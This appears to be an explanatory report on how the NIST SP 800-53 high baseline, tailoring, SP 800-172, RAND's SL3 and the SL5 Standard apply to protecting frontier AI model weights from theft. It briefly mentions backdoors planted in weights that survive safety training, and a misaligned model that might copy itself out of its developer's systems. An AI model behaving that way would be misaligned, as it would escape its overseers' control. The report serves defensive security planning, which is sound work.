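# Applying the NIST SP 800-53 High Baseline to the Protection of Frontier AI Model Weights

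## Model weights and the federal control catalog

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security standards that US federal agencies follow for their computer systems. Its main catalog of safeguards is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting selections from the catalog for systems where a breach would do that level of harm. Some AI developers and security analysts now look to the catalog for ways to protect the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. How well it suits that purpose depends partly on what weights are and where they are kept, and partly on how the catalog works.

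### What a thief gets

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a US research institute, describes them as "the learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive data sets." Once training ends, the weights are one or more ordinary files.

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters as an example. Its developer stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, so the weights take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a solid-state drive the size of a matchbox. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 2 terabytes. At 4 bits, it would take up half a terabyte but lose some quality. A thief who can run code on a system with access to the weights could shrink them this way before taking them.

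A stolen copy of the weights is identical to the original, and the developer still has the original, so no missing file reveals the theft. The thief skips the research, data collection and computing time that went into training, and needs only enough hardware to run the model. The developer enforces its usage rules on its own servers, so they no longer apply to the copy, and the thief can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer trained into it. The developer cannot revoke the copy as it could a stolen password. The copy is slightly less useful to the thief than the original is to the developer, because the thief lacks the developer's serving software, staff and next model, and because models become outdated quickly.

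### One model's weights from training to use

Training takes place on accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips built for this kind of arithmetic. The example model is too large for one chip, so the training software splits the weights across many chips, which constantly exchange data as they adjust their shares. The weights must be readable inside the chip for the arithmetic to work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force of security engineers, therefore calls for tamper protection around accelerators' compute cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. It also calls for encryption on the links between chips.

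Long training runs fail often, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and if the software stores the weights and both averages at 32 bits, each checkpoint of the example model comes to 12 terabytes. A thief can ignore the averages, round off the weights and leave with 1 terabyte. If the team keeps fifty checkpoints, it has fifty usable models on disk, and the last few are almost as good as the final one. Many people and programs touch the weights at this stage:

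- the researchers who launch and debug runs
- the engineers who operate the cluster
- the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines
- the training code, with all the outside libraries it loads
- the technicians who replace failed chips and drives
- the cloud provider's staff, if the developer rents the cluster

After training, the finished weights go into long-term storage, and routine work creates more copies. Backup software copies them, and teams make compressed versions and fine-tuned versions (versions trained a little further for some purpose). Thiergart and colleagues list four kinds of work that need direct access to weights: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). Storage administrators can usually access the files too, as can any automated job whose account has permission to read them. The company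 may not have a complete record of who and what has access.

Serving, the stage at which the model answers requests, produces the most copies. Each replica, or running instance of the model, loads the full weights from storage into a server's memory and then into its accelerators. If an accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, one replica of the example model needs at least five of them, and more in practice, because the chips also need memory for the requests they are processing. Five hundred replicas would mean five hundred live copies on at least 2,500 chips, perhaps spread across several data centers and perhaps in buildings owned by other companies. Deployment software distributes the weights, inference software reads them, and on-call engineers log in to the machines when something breaks. Customers only send and receive text, but the program that processes their text runs on the same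 machines as the weights.

In 2024, RAND advised developers to keep every copy of a model's weights on a small number of monitored, access-controlled systems and to authorize fewer people to access them. It noted that developers had not widely adopted these measures but judged them feasible within a year. The advice is harder to follow for a model with many users because the number of copies rises with demand.

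### How the catalog works

NIST sorts the controls in SP 800-53 into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, and SC for system and communications protection. The controls in each family are numbered, and some have enhancements that strengthen them, numbered in parentheses.

SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, is a single sentence that requires protecting the confidentiality, the integrity or both of certain information at rest, with a blank for specifying the information. It does not specify who must protect it. In the bulletin announcing the catalog's fifth revision, NIST explained that it had removed the responsible party, whether "information system" or "organization," from the control statements so that each one would describe an outcome.

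The choice and the blank in SC-28 are what NIST calls organization-defined parameters. The choice between confidentiality and integrity is a selection from a fixed list, and the blank is an assignment, which the organization fills in with its own words. A developer could write "all model weights and checkpoints" or "customer billing records" in the blank, and in either case it could truthfully report that it had implemented SC-28. An outsider therefore learns little from a claim of compliance without seeing the parameter values. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) makes those values a permanent part of the control once the organization sets them, and has the organization record them in its security plans.

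SC-28 has three enhancements. SC-28(1) adds encryption, SC-28(2) moves information to offline storage, and SC-28(3) covers the safekeeping of cryptographic keys. The high baseline includes only SC-28 itself and SC-28(1). SC-28 applies to information "at rest", which covers weight files in storage but not the weights that an accelerator is computing with.

### How an organization arrives at the high baseline

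SP 800-53B lists the controls in each baseline. To choose a baseline, an organization separately rates the harm that would result if its system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system, and the organization uses the baseline for that level as a starting point.

NIST lists the entries in each baseline in tables, one per control family. The high baseline contains 370 entries, made up of 188 controls and 182 enhancements. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an independent tally, gives the same total, along with 287 for the moderate baseline and 149 for the low one. Vendors' pages often give other totals because they mix in the baselines of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, which adds its own controls. The high baseline includes 83 entries that the moderate one lacks, including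 penetration testing (CA-8), monitoring of accounts for atypical usage (AC-2(12)) and tamper resistance and detection (SR-9).

NIST has updated the control catalog since 2020 but has not changed the baselines in SP 800-53B. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 on August 27, 2025, in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable. The release added one control, SA-24, and two enhancements, SA-15(13) and SI-2(7), so the high baseline includes none of them. Release 5.2.0 is the latest release listed on NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), which NIST last updated in July 2026.

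In designing the baselines, NIST assumed that information stays useful for days or weeks, that several people use each system, that systems are general-purpose and networked, and that the organization has the resources to implement the controls. It also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who get into a network and stay there). According to NIST, an organization facing such conditions will probably need more controls from the catalog.

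For a company guarding frontier weights, those two conditions are a large part of the problem. The full catalog covers more than the baselines do, and NIST names foreign intelligence entities among the threats it is meant to address. But "high" in "high baseline" describes how bad a breach would be, not how strong an attacker the baseline's 370 entries would stop.

### Tailoring

NIST expects organizations to change the baseline, a process it calls tailoring. An organization decides which controls several systems will share, removes controls that do not apply, and fills in the parameters. Where it cannot implement a control, it may substitute another that gives comparable protection, which NIST calls a compensating control. In NIST's example, a small organization without enough staff to separate duties audits more often instead. An organization can also add controls from the rest of the catalog.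 A developer worried about a single dishonest employee could add AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve an action and is in none of the three security baselines.

Backups show why tailoring matters for weights. The high baseline calls for an alternate storage site (CP-6) and the transfer of backups to it (CP-9(5)). This is sensible for a payroll database, but if the backups of the example model's cluster include the weights, the transfer puts another 1-terabyte copy in another building, against RAND's advice to keep copies few. NIST lists both entries as supporting only availability, and an organization may drop either one if its availability rating alone would not require it. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. A developer that rated confidentiality high and availability moderate could therefore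 drop CP-9(5), which enters only at the high level, but not CP-6, which enters at moderate.

NIST requires organizations to account for every control in the baseline and record a reason for each one they remove, and a responsible official must approve each removal. But that official works inside the organization, so a private developer's decisions may stay within the company unless a customer or regulator asks to see them.

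### Whom the catalog binds

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, require agencies to implement a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls in federal information systems. NIST defines a federal information system as one that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization operates on an agency's behalf. The Act's requirements exclude national security systems, for which a separate interagency committee issues guidance. Other organizations may use the catalog voluntarily.

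An AI developer's training cluster, when used for the developer's own work, therefore falls outside the mandate. If the developer also runs a model on an agency's behalf, the mandate covers the system that runs it but not the research cluster. The same 1-terabyte file of weights could be on both a server that must meet federal requirements and one that need not, so a thief could steal it from the latter.

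A developer that adopts the catalog voluntarily has to decide how far to rely on it, and there are three main views. The first is that the developer should adopt the high baseline as it stands and set its parameters with weights in mind. The second, which Thiergart and colleagues put into practice, is that the baseline needs rewriting for weights through an overlay, a published set of changes to the catalog for one kind of system. The third, which RAND follows with its five security levels, is that the developer should start from the attackers it expects to face and choose safeguards that would stop them.

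## The case for adopting the high baseline as it stands

The argument for adopting the high baseline unchanged is mostly practical. The list of controls already exists and is free, and NIST invites any organization that handles information, including private companies, to use it. A government customer or a regulator could require an AI developer to use it today by naming a document and an impact level.

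Federal agencies and their contractors have used the catalog since it was published in 2005, so many engineers have implemented its controls and many auditors have checked them. NIST also publishes a companion, SP 800-53A, with procedures for testing the controls, so an assessor at an AI company does not have to devise a test for SC-28. Any change to the baselines goes through public review, which makes them slow to change but also hard for one company to weaken.

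This record shows that organizations can implement the controls and that assessors can check them, but not how often the controls stop a skilled thief.

A developer also rarely starts from nothing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points to published tables that match SP 800-53 controls to those in other standards. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, can look up which controls it already has in some form and work on the rest.

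### A recommendation for unreleased weights

Barrett and colleagues wrote the profile to help developers of large general-purpose models apply NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The high baseline often comes up in discussions of AI security because of the profile's guidance on weights, and the exact conditions in that guidance matter.

Barrett and colleagues recommend, as a "general guideline," that developers protect the integrity and confidentiality of "proprietary or unreleased foundation model parameter weights" by implementing the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or "an approximate equivalent." The alternatives they name include the "high-impact system baseline" and SP 800-172, a NIST publication on defending against skilled attackers.

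The high baseline is therefore one of several acceptable choices, and a developer could follow the recommendation fully without consulting SP 800-53B. The choices differ greatly in the work they require. The Cybersecurity Framework lists security outcomes, and each organization picks its own controls to reach them, while the high baseline lists 370 specific entries.

The recommendation also leaves out availability, which fits the problem. A developer that worries about theft has little reason to build more backup sites.

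In the same passage, Barrett and colleagues describe measures that go beyond the baseline. They cite Anthropic's requirement that more than one person authorize access to the systems on which it develops and deploys frontier models, and the commitment that several developers made to the White House in 2023 to run insider-threat detection programs. They also note that RAND includes high-impact system standards in SL4, the second-highest of its five security levels. These passages support the high baseline more as a minimum for unreleased weights than as complete protection.

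### Rating the example model

An organization that follows NIST's method first rates its information using FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), and only then selects a baseline. The standard is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for private companies.

The rating measures how much harm a loss would do, regardless of how likely the loss is. NIST tells organizations to consider threats and vulnerabilities afterward, when they assess risk. NIST defines low impact as a "limited adverse effect on organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals." The definitions of moderate and high impact, which the training site Cybrary lists alongside it, change only the adjective, to "serious" and "severe or catastrophic."

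Suppose the developer of the hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model has not released the weights, and has found in testing that the model, once someone removes its refusals, gives real help to a person attacking hospital computer networks.

If a thief copies the 1-terabyte weight file, the developer still has the original and its daily work continues. But its assets lose value, because a competitor can run the model without paying for the training, and patients may die if the thief uses the model against hospitals. The developer therefore rates confidentiality high.

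In an attack on integrity, an intruder could alter the weights to add a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. All five hundred replicas would load the altered file. Retraining may not help, since Barrett and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers failed to remove backdoors from language models with standard safety training. The developer could go back to a clean checkpoint if the intruder had not tampered with the early ones too. The harm is serious, so the developer rates integrity moderate. If customers used the model to run a power grid, the rating would have to be high.

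If an attacker makes the weights unreachable, customers' products stop working until the developer reloads the weights from a backup. The developer rates availability as moderate.

The developer uses these ratings to select a baseline by applying the high-water mark, a rule in the companion standard FIPS 200. Under this rule the highest rating sets the level, so ratings of high, moderate and moderate make this a high-impact system. NIST's reason for the rule is that a compromise of one objective usually affects the others. For example, an intruder who steals the weights through an administrator's account can often use the same account to change them.

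The rule also gives developers a reason to isolate their weights. Because the rating applies to a whole system, a developer that keeps its weights on the general company network must bring that entire network up to the high baseline. If it moves the weights to a separate system, the 370 entries apply to far fewer machines.

### Whether harm to outsiders counts

The high rating for confidentiality was based on potential harm to the patients, who have no connection to the developer. It is not clear that harm to them counts under FIPS 199. The definition refers to the organization's operations, the organization's assets and "individuals." Ross and Swanson say the ratings are meant to reflect "potential impact on agency assets and operations," which suggests that an organization should mainly consider its own losses.

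However, the definition does not limit "individuals" to employees, customers or people named in the organization's files. SP 800-53B also uses broader language, including harm to "other organizations, or the Nation" in the harm that a baseline should match. That wording fits model theft better, although SP 800-53B still relies on FIPS 199 for the rating itself.

The two readings differ little for a federal agency, because it exists to serve the public and serious harm to the public is usually a failure of its mission as well. A private developer's mission is whatever its owners decide. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital in another country, the company may not lose money or miss any deadlines.

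If a large company with several products and a stronger model due in a few months counted only its own losses, it could reasonably call the theft serious but not severe. The confidentiality impact level would then fall to moderate, the system would become moderate-impact, and the baseline would shrink from 370 entries to 287.

A small company whose only asset is the same model would have to call the theft catastrophic, and would therefore need the high baseline. On the narrow reading, then, the level of protection depends on the owner's finances and not on how dangerous the model is. That is a poor way to protect the public, and a regulator that relied on FIPS 199 would need to rule out the narrow reading in writing.

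The developer has to work out the rating for itself, because SP 800-60, NIST's guidance on assigning ratings to different kinds of information, is of little help for model weights. The 2008 edition sorts information by the work that federal agencies do, and it predates large language models, so it has no entry for weights. The developer could borrow a broad type such as research and development, but that type covers everything from survey results to laboratory notes, and a typical rating for such material is almost no guide to rating a frontier model.

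### Open-weight models

Suppose the developer of the example model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as some developers do. The file is no longer secret, so confidentiality drops to low. Availability probably drops to low as well, because thousands of other people now have copies.

Integrity matters at least as much when the weights are public. People who download the model trust that the official file is the one the developer trained. An attacker who replaces it with an altered version reaches everyone who downloads it afterward, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The whole system is moderate if the developer rates this harm moderate, but a severe rating returns it to high under the high-water mark, even though nothing about the system is secret.

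| | Unreleased; harm to outsiders counts | Unreleased; only a large developer's own losses count | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | Moderate | Low |
| Integrity | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Availability | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Level of the system | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Entries in the baseline | 370 | 287 | 287 |

These ratings are judgments, and another developer could defend different ones.

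Publication also allows some tailoring. NIST lists MP-5, which covers the transport of storage media, among the controls that support only confidentiality. With confidentiality rated low, the developer can make a good case for dropping MP-5 from the moderate baseline, since there is no point in guarding a drive that contains a public file.

The lower rating starts on the day of release. Until then the developer may still decide against release, perhaps because a late test finds a dangerous capability, and a theft would remove that option. The recommendation from Barrett and colleagues is consistent with this, since it covers "unreleased" weights whatever the developer plans to do with them. If the training cluster already holds the next model, it remains a high-impact system after the current model is released.

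### What NIST leaves out of the baselines

The main objection to this view comes from NIST itself, in its list of conditions that the baselines do not address and that will probably call for more controls. The list has five entries, which bear on a frontier developer as follows:

- **Insider threats exist within the organization.** This holds for any developer with more than a handful of staff, given how many people work close to the weights.
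- **Advanced persistent threats exist within the organization.** The important word is "within." NIST built the baselines without assuming that a skilled attacker already has a foothold in the network. A company with something that foreign intelligence services want should assume that one may.
- **The systems handle classified information.** For most developers they do not. A developer that runs its model on a classified government network is in a different position, and has to follow separate rules there.
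- **Laws or policies require specialized protection for the information.** This would hold if a government wrote specific rules for weights.
- **The systems communicate across different security domains.** A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy. Serving arguably meets this condition, because requests from the public internet end up on the machines that hold the weights.

At least two of the five conditions apply to every frontier developer, including the two that matter most for theft. The high baseline is hard to defend as sufficient for protecting weights because NIST, which wrote it, expects it to fall short under these conditions.

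The objection can also be taken too far, because the high baseline does include controls that limit what a dishonest employee can do. It requires separating duties (AC-5), giving people only the access their work requires (AC-6), and disabling the accounts of people who pose a high risk (AC-2(13)). A developer that did all of this well would be much better protected than one that did not. NIST warns that the baseline as a whole falls short, but does not say by how much.

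NIST also assumes that an organization has the resources to implement the controls, but concedes that this assumption can fail for small businesses. The largest AI companies can clearly afford to implement the high baseline's 370 controls and control enhancements. A start-up with forty employees and a capable model may not be able to, although its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

### Adding controls to the baseline

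Supporters of the high baseline answer that NIST meant it as a starting point. NIST encourages organizations to "make maximum use of the control catalog" to supplement the baselines. A developer that faces insiders and skilled attackers can adopt the 370 entries and then add controls that the baseline lacks.

NIST has also done some of the selecting. In May 2026 it published the current edition of SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), which is intended to protect against advanced persistent threats. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or policy requires people to safeguard. The document is for contractors and other outside organizations that hold such material in connection with a critical program or an especially valuable asset. It directly replaces the original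 2021 edition, and NIST numbered it Revision 3 only to match the companion document it supplements. According to NIST, the revision expands the requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain security.

The requirements assume that an attacker may get in despite good defenses. In the September 2025 draft of the revision, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) group them under three strategies: making systems hard to penetrate, limiting the damage when someone does get in, and keeping the organization working during and after an attack. Several of the measures they describe would suit weights well:

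- Two people must approve certain sensitive actions. The developer of the example model could apply this to any command that copies the full 1-terabyte file.
- The organization keeps long-term storage inside isolated areas of its network. The fifty training checkpoints would then sit in one guarded place.
- The organization regularly restores its systems to a known good state, which removes an intruder who has settled in.
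- The organization sets up decoys. A developer could create a large file that looks like a checkpoint but contains random numbers, and treat any attempt to open it as an alarm.

Each requirement in SP 800-172 lists the SP 800-53 control it comes from, such as SC-26 for the decoy requirement. A developer can therefore add the source control to the high baseline without reconciling two sets of terms. NIST has also published matching assessment procedures, SP 800-172A, so the additions can keep one of the baseline's main advantages, that outside assessors know how to check it.

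SP 800-172 does not fit perfectly on top of the high baseline, however, because NIST designed it to supplement SP 800-171, a shorter list of requirements for contractors that draws on the moderate baseline. Some of the enhanced requirements restore moderate-baseline controls that SP 800-171 leaves out, and a developer that has adopted the high baseline already has those. The developer has to identify which requirements are new.

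In most cases, no federal agency selects security requirements for an AI developer's own weights, because they are not normally government information. Pillitteri and Ross make the requirements binding only when an agency selects them and writes them into a contract, and they do not expect an agency to select them all. Adoption takes time even among defense contractors. The law firm Wiley reported in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) that the Department of War had not yet added the revision to its program for certifying contractors' security.

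The reply weakens the view it defends. Much of the high baseline's appeal is that everyone means the same thing by it, so a customer can ask for it by name and compare developers. That becomes harder once each developer adds its own selection of controls and sets their parameters as it likes. A customer who wants protection against skilled attackers then has to ask for the high baseline plus a specific list of additions, which someone has to write.

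### Settling the impact level

Two different kinds of work would do the most to settle whether a given set of weights should be categorized as high impact.

A regulator, a government customer or the industry itself could state that developers must rate the loss of weights by the harm to anyone, including other organizations and the country as a whole. The rule could use NIST's phrasing in SP 800-53B and would take one sentence. Without it, each developer decides for itself whose harm to count, and a company that wants a shorter list of controls can reasonably argue for one. NIST's work on AI does not settle the question, because the draft outline that assumes the moderate baseline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI, a different kind of system from a frontier model.

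The other is evidence about what a thief could do with the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers use red teams, groups that probe a model as an adversary would, to look for dangerous capabilities. They list a model's potential for misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among the factors that can make its impact severe or catastrophic. A high rating for confidentiality should rest on red-team findings of this kind, and a developer can put them next to the rating in its security plan.

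The tests would need to compare the example model with models anyone can download, because the harm from a theft is only the harm the thief could not have done anyway. If a downloadable model gives nearly the same help to someone attacking a hospital, stealing the example model adds little, and a moderate rating may be fair. If nothing public comes close, the rating should be high. Stronger models keep being published, so the result can change, and the model's developer would have to repeat the comparison from time to time.

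## The case for rewriting the catalog as an overlay for weights

Once each developer adds its own controls to the high baseline, a customer can no longer ask for the result by name. An overlay solves this by publishing the additions. NIST's email bulletin *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay's writer can select controls from the catalog, modify them, fill in their parameters and add guidance for a particular kind of system. A company that tailors a baseline makes the same kinds of changes, but only for itself and in its own security plan.

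Supporters of an overlay for weights want to keep the catalog's controls, assessors and vocabulary. But they think the parameters the catalog leaves blank matter too much to leave to each developer, and that people who understand AI clusters should set them once, in public.

### One control from start to finish

IA-3, Device Identification and Authentication, is in both the moderate and high baselines. It requires an organization to identify and authenticate the devices it specifies before they connect to its systems. The organization chooses to apply the rule to one or more of local, remote and network connections.

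NIST's discussion of IA-3 allows an organization to apply the control to only a few types of device, because authenticating devices on a large scale is difficult. Its examples of how to recognize a device include network addresses, which an intruder can fake, as well as much stronger cryptographic methods. As with SC-28, a developer could comply on paper by writing "employee laptops" in the blank, and the control would then not apply to any chip that holds weights.

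In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues copy NIST's text word for word and fill the blank with "AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves." A Weight Enclave is the isolated part of a network where systems may touch the protected weights directly. They select all three types of connection. They then add guidance on how the accelerators should prove their identity:

- Each accelerator uses cryptography anchored in a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that holds secret keys and that ordinary software cannot alter.
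- Accelerators authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the host, which is the server they are installed in.
- When an accelerator starts up, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. Anyone about to send it data can check the signature first. This is called remote attestation.

Suppose an intruder takes over a server in the cluster that trains the example model and makes it pose as an accelerator to receive a share of the weights. If the real accelerators identify each other only by network address, this may work. If they follow the guidance, they send nothing, because the server has no valid key to sign with. If the intruder instead installs altered firmware on a genuine accelerator, the signature is valid but the record does not match the authorized firmware.

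The rewritten control still has two weaknesses. The blank names only accelerators, so a developer that also wants its storage servers to prove their identity has to extend it. The hardware root of trust appears only in the guidance, and NIST's requirement is unchanged, so an assessor who tests only the requirement checks that the accelerators authenticate and could pass a cluster that uses a weak method. A developer can close this gap by making the guidance binding in its security plan.

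### Reasons for building on SP 800-53

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing an overlay instead of a new standard. SP 800-53 has a long record and is the usual choice for organizations with high security needs. A company that already implements NIST's controls can easily adopt an overlay. An overlay also shows only what is new, which they compare to a "diff," a list of the changes between two versions of a file.

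IA-3 supports the last two reasons. An engineer who already knows the control can find out what to change by reading two parameter values and two short paragraphs of guidance. The long record is less persuasive because it comes mostly from ordinary government and business systems, few of which have thousands of chips continuously exchanging pieces of a secret file.

A list of differences from a baseline is also useful only if the reader knows the baseline. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 needs many more controls than they list, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, but they have not yet specified which ones. They plan to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. Until they publish that overlay, a developer cannot reach SL5 by following their document alone.

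### Designing for the strongest attackers

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the standard, started work in March 2025. About 100 people take part in its technical track, including security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data center companies. The task force wants developers to prepare early enough that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is not asking them to operate at SL5 now.

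Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and state infrastructure. Their main use case is a developer whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. They argue that such a model is worth more for doing research inside the company than for serving customers, and that other states would have strong reasons to steal it.

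The most drastic part of the design is the air gap. The SL5 Network, where the developer trains its covered models and uses them internally, has no connection to any outside network. The example model could not run there, because its five hundred replicas answer requests from the internet. To sell access to a covered model, the developer would have to serve it from another system, and a thief would try that system first.

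The Weight Enclaves are inside the SL5 Network and have stricter rules:

- Only systems that need direct access to weights run there, with as little software as possible. The developer must test and sign all code before it enters.
- Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments.
- Each enclave stays within one building. Equipment at its edge physically limits how fast data can leave.
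- Transfers too large for that limit travel on encrypted drives.

The limit on outgoing data is a useful defense because weights are large. At an illustrative limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending out the example model's 1-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, even if every other defense had failed.

The buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms where people handle intelligence material. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and double-door entrances that admit only authorized people. SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for these construction rules, so an overlay built on it has to take them from elsewhere, and Thiergart and colleagues put them in a separate chapter.

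The standard is a first draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues updated it in June, and that edition contains 43 controls in ten families. They chose controls that take years to prepare, such as those that depend on new buildings, new hardware or a program for vetting staff. The March edition has no controls from the audit (AU) or media protection (MP) families, although the design relies on carrying encrypted drives between buildings. The gap is deliberate, since a developer can set up logging much faster than it can put up a shielded building, but later editions will have a lot to add.

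They also defer measures against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend and might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems. They treat such a model as a kind of insider and expect many of the defenses against states to work against it too.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service without the government's help. They also do not know whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, or whether encrypted links between distant buildings can withstand an attack by a state.

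If the links between enclaves in different cities are not safe enough, the enclaves could exchange large amounts of data only by moving drives, and training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could train separately and combine their updates once a day by courier.

### A list that developers could adopt within a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the list so that a developer could implement it step by step in six to twelve months.

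RAND's list is shorter than the high and moderate baselines, but not necessarily weaker. A short list can include controls that are in no baseline, such as two-person approval, and leave out those that do nothing to stop theft, such as the alternate storage site for backups. The list's strength depends on which controls RAND chose and how it set their parameters.

A developer that implements SL3 is defending itself against criminal groups and its own staff, two of the more likely sources of theft. It cannot claim that SL3 makes it safe from a state, but it can start immediately, without waiting for chip makers to redesign their products or for contractors to finish a shielded building.

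### What the government has written so far

In August 2025, NIST announced its own project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), with a concept paper released for comment (NIST, 2025). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The renaming did not change any document NIST had already issued.

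NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five use cases for the planned overlays: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers. NIST names model weights among the components that the overlays may address. The AI developer use case matters most here, since the other four mainly concern organizations that use AI.

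NIST (2026) shows its method most fully in the annotated outline for predictive AI that it released in January. NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and matches each attack to controls that would counter it. It then identifies the controls it assumes an organization already has, and tailors controls to the use case.

The outline's table of eleven sample controls marks each part that NIST intends to change. NIST marks the discussion, the explanatory text that follows a control, in all eleven. It marks the parameters in only one, RA-5 (vulnerability scanning), and the requirement itself in none. An organization that applied these samples would get better advice about AI but would still set most of the parameters itself. Thiergart and colleagues go further by setting the parameter in IA-3.

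In the outline, NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST plans to state this assumption in the overview volume for the whole series, so it could also apply to the overlay for AI developers. The assumption would suit a company that uses AI to screen job applications, one of NIST's two examples. But a developer that rated its unreleased weights high-impact would have to work out for itself how the overlay fits with the high baseline. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would revise it if needed.

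If NIST derived its list of controls only from the taxonomy, it could miss the most ordinary kind of theft. The taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit how a model learns and responds, such as planting false examples in its training data. A thief who copies a weight file with an administrator's stolen password needs none of these techniques. NIST does include some relevant controls in its sample, such as SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration.

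Progress has been slow. NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the overlay for predictive AI by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. Its project page, last updated in October 2026, lists no public draft of any overlay. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy, focused on AI agents, and took comments until December 18.

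The overlay for developers may also turn out to be only a mapping. NIST describes its purpose as mapping SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, which covers secure software development for generative AI, and to a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. A mapping would help a developer find the controls that match a practice it already follows. But if NIST went no further, each developer would still decide which accelerators, if any, IA-3 covers.

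NIST is also addressing these systems in a draft on the security of AI data centers, SP 800-239. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft compares AI data centers with older supercomputing systems to find gaps in their security. It divides responsibility for security among data center operators, their tenants and model owners, but assigns most of the measures to the operators. It could therefore help a developer that rents its cluster decide what to ask of the operator. The draft is voluntary for private companies and is not an overlay.

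The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, already uses its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) for AI systems that it operates or that contractors operate on its behalf. The guide takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, an instruction that selects SP 800-53 controls for national security systems. CNSSI 1253 selects controls separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas NIST's baselines apply one overall level to a system. Separate selection would suit weights, since theft is a much greater concern than an outage.

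DoD listed the threats at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to use and monitoring, and the controls to consider first. It drew the threats from interviews with its own experts and from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems. The guide mainly sets priorities among existing controls. System owners decide which controls are appropriate and feasible, but they must record any departures from the baseline and track the resulting risks. Like the federal mandate for SP 800-53, the guide does not apply to a developer's own research cluster.

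### How far each effort changes the baseline

| | Starting point | What it changes | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 controls | SP 800-53 | Adapts 262 controls to protect weights | Organized crime and insiders |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 Standard | SP 800-53, with Impact Level 6 to follow | Fills some blanks and adds guidance in 43 controls; adds building rules | The most capable states |
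| NIST, COSIS outline for predictive AI | Moderate baseline | Mostly rewrites the discussion of controls | Attacks in NIST's taxonomy |
| DoD, tailoring guide | CNSSI 1253 | Sets priorities among existing controls | Attacks in ATLAS and those its experts named |

The totals of 262 and 43 are not comparable, because a developer that follows the SL5 Standard is also expected to implement most of a high-security baseline. The SL5 Standard also leaves some parameters open. For AC-3(2), the two-person rule, Thiergart and colleagues let each developer define which actions need approval, with an emphasis on operations that involve covered models. Two developers could both follow the standard and still differ on whether an engineer needs a colleague's approval to copy a checkpoint.

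### Whether AI developers should write their own rules

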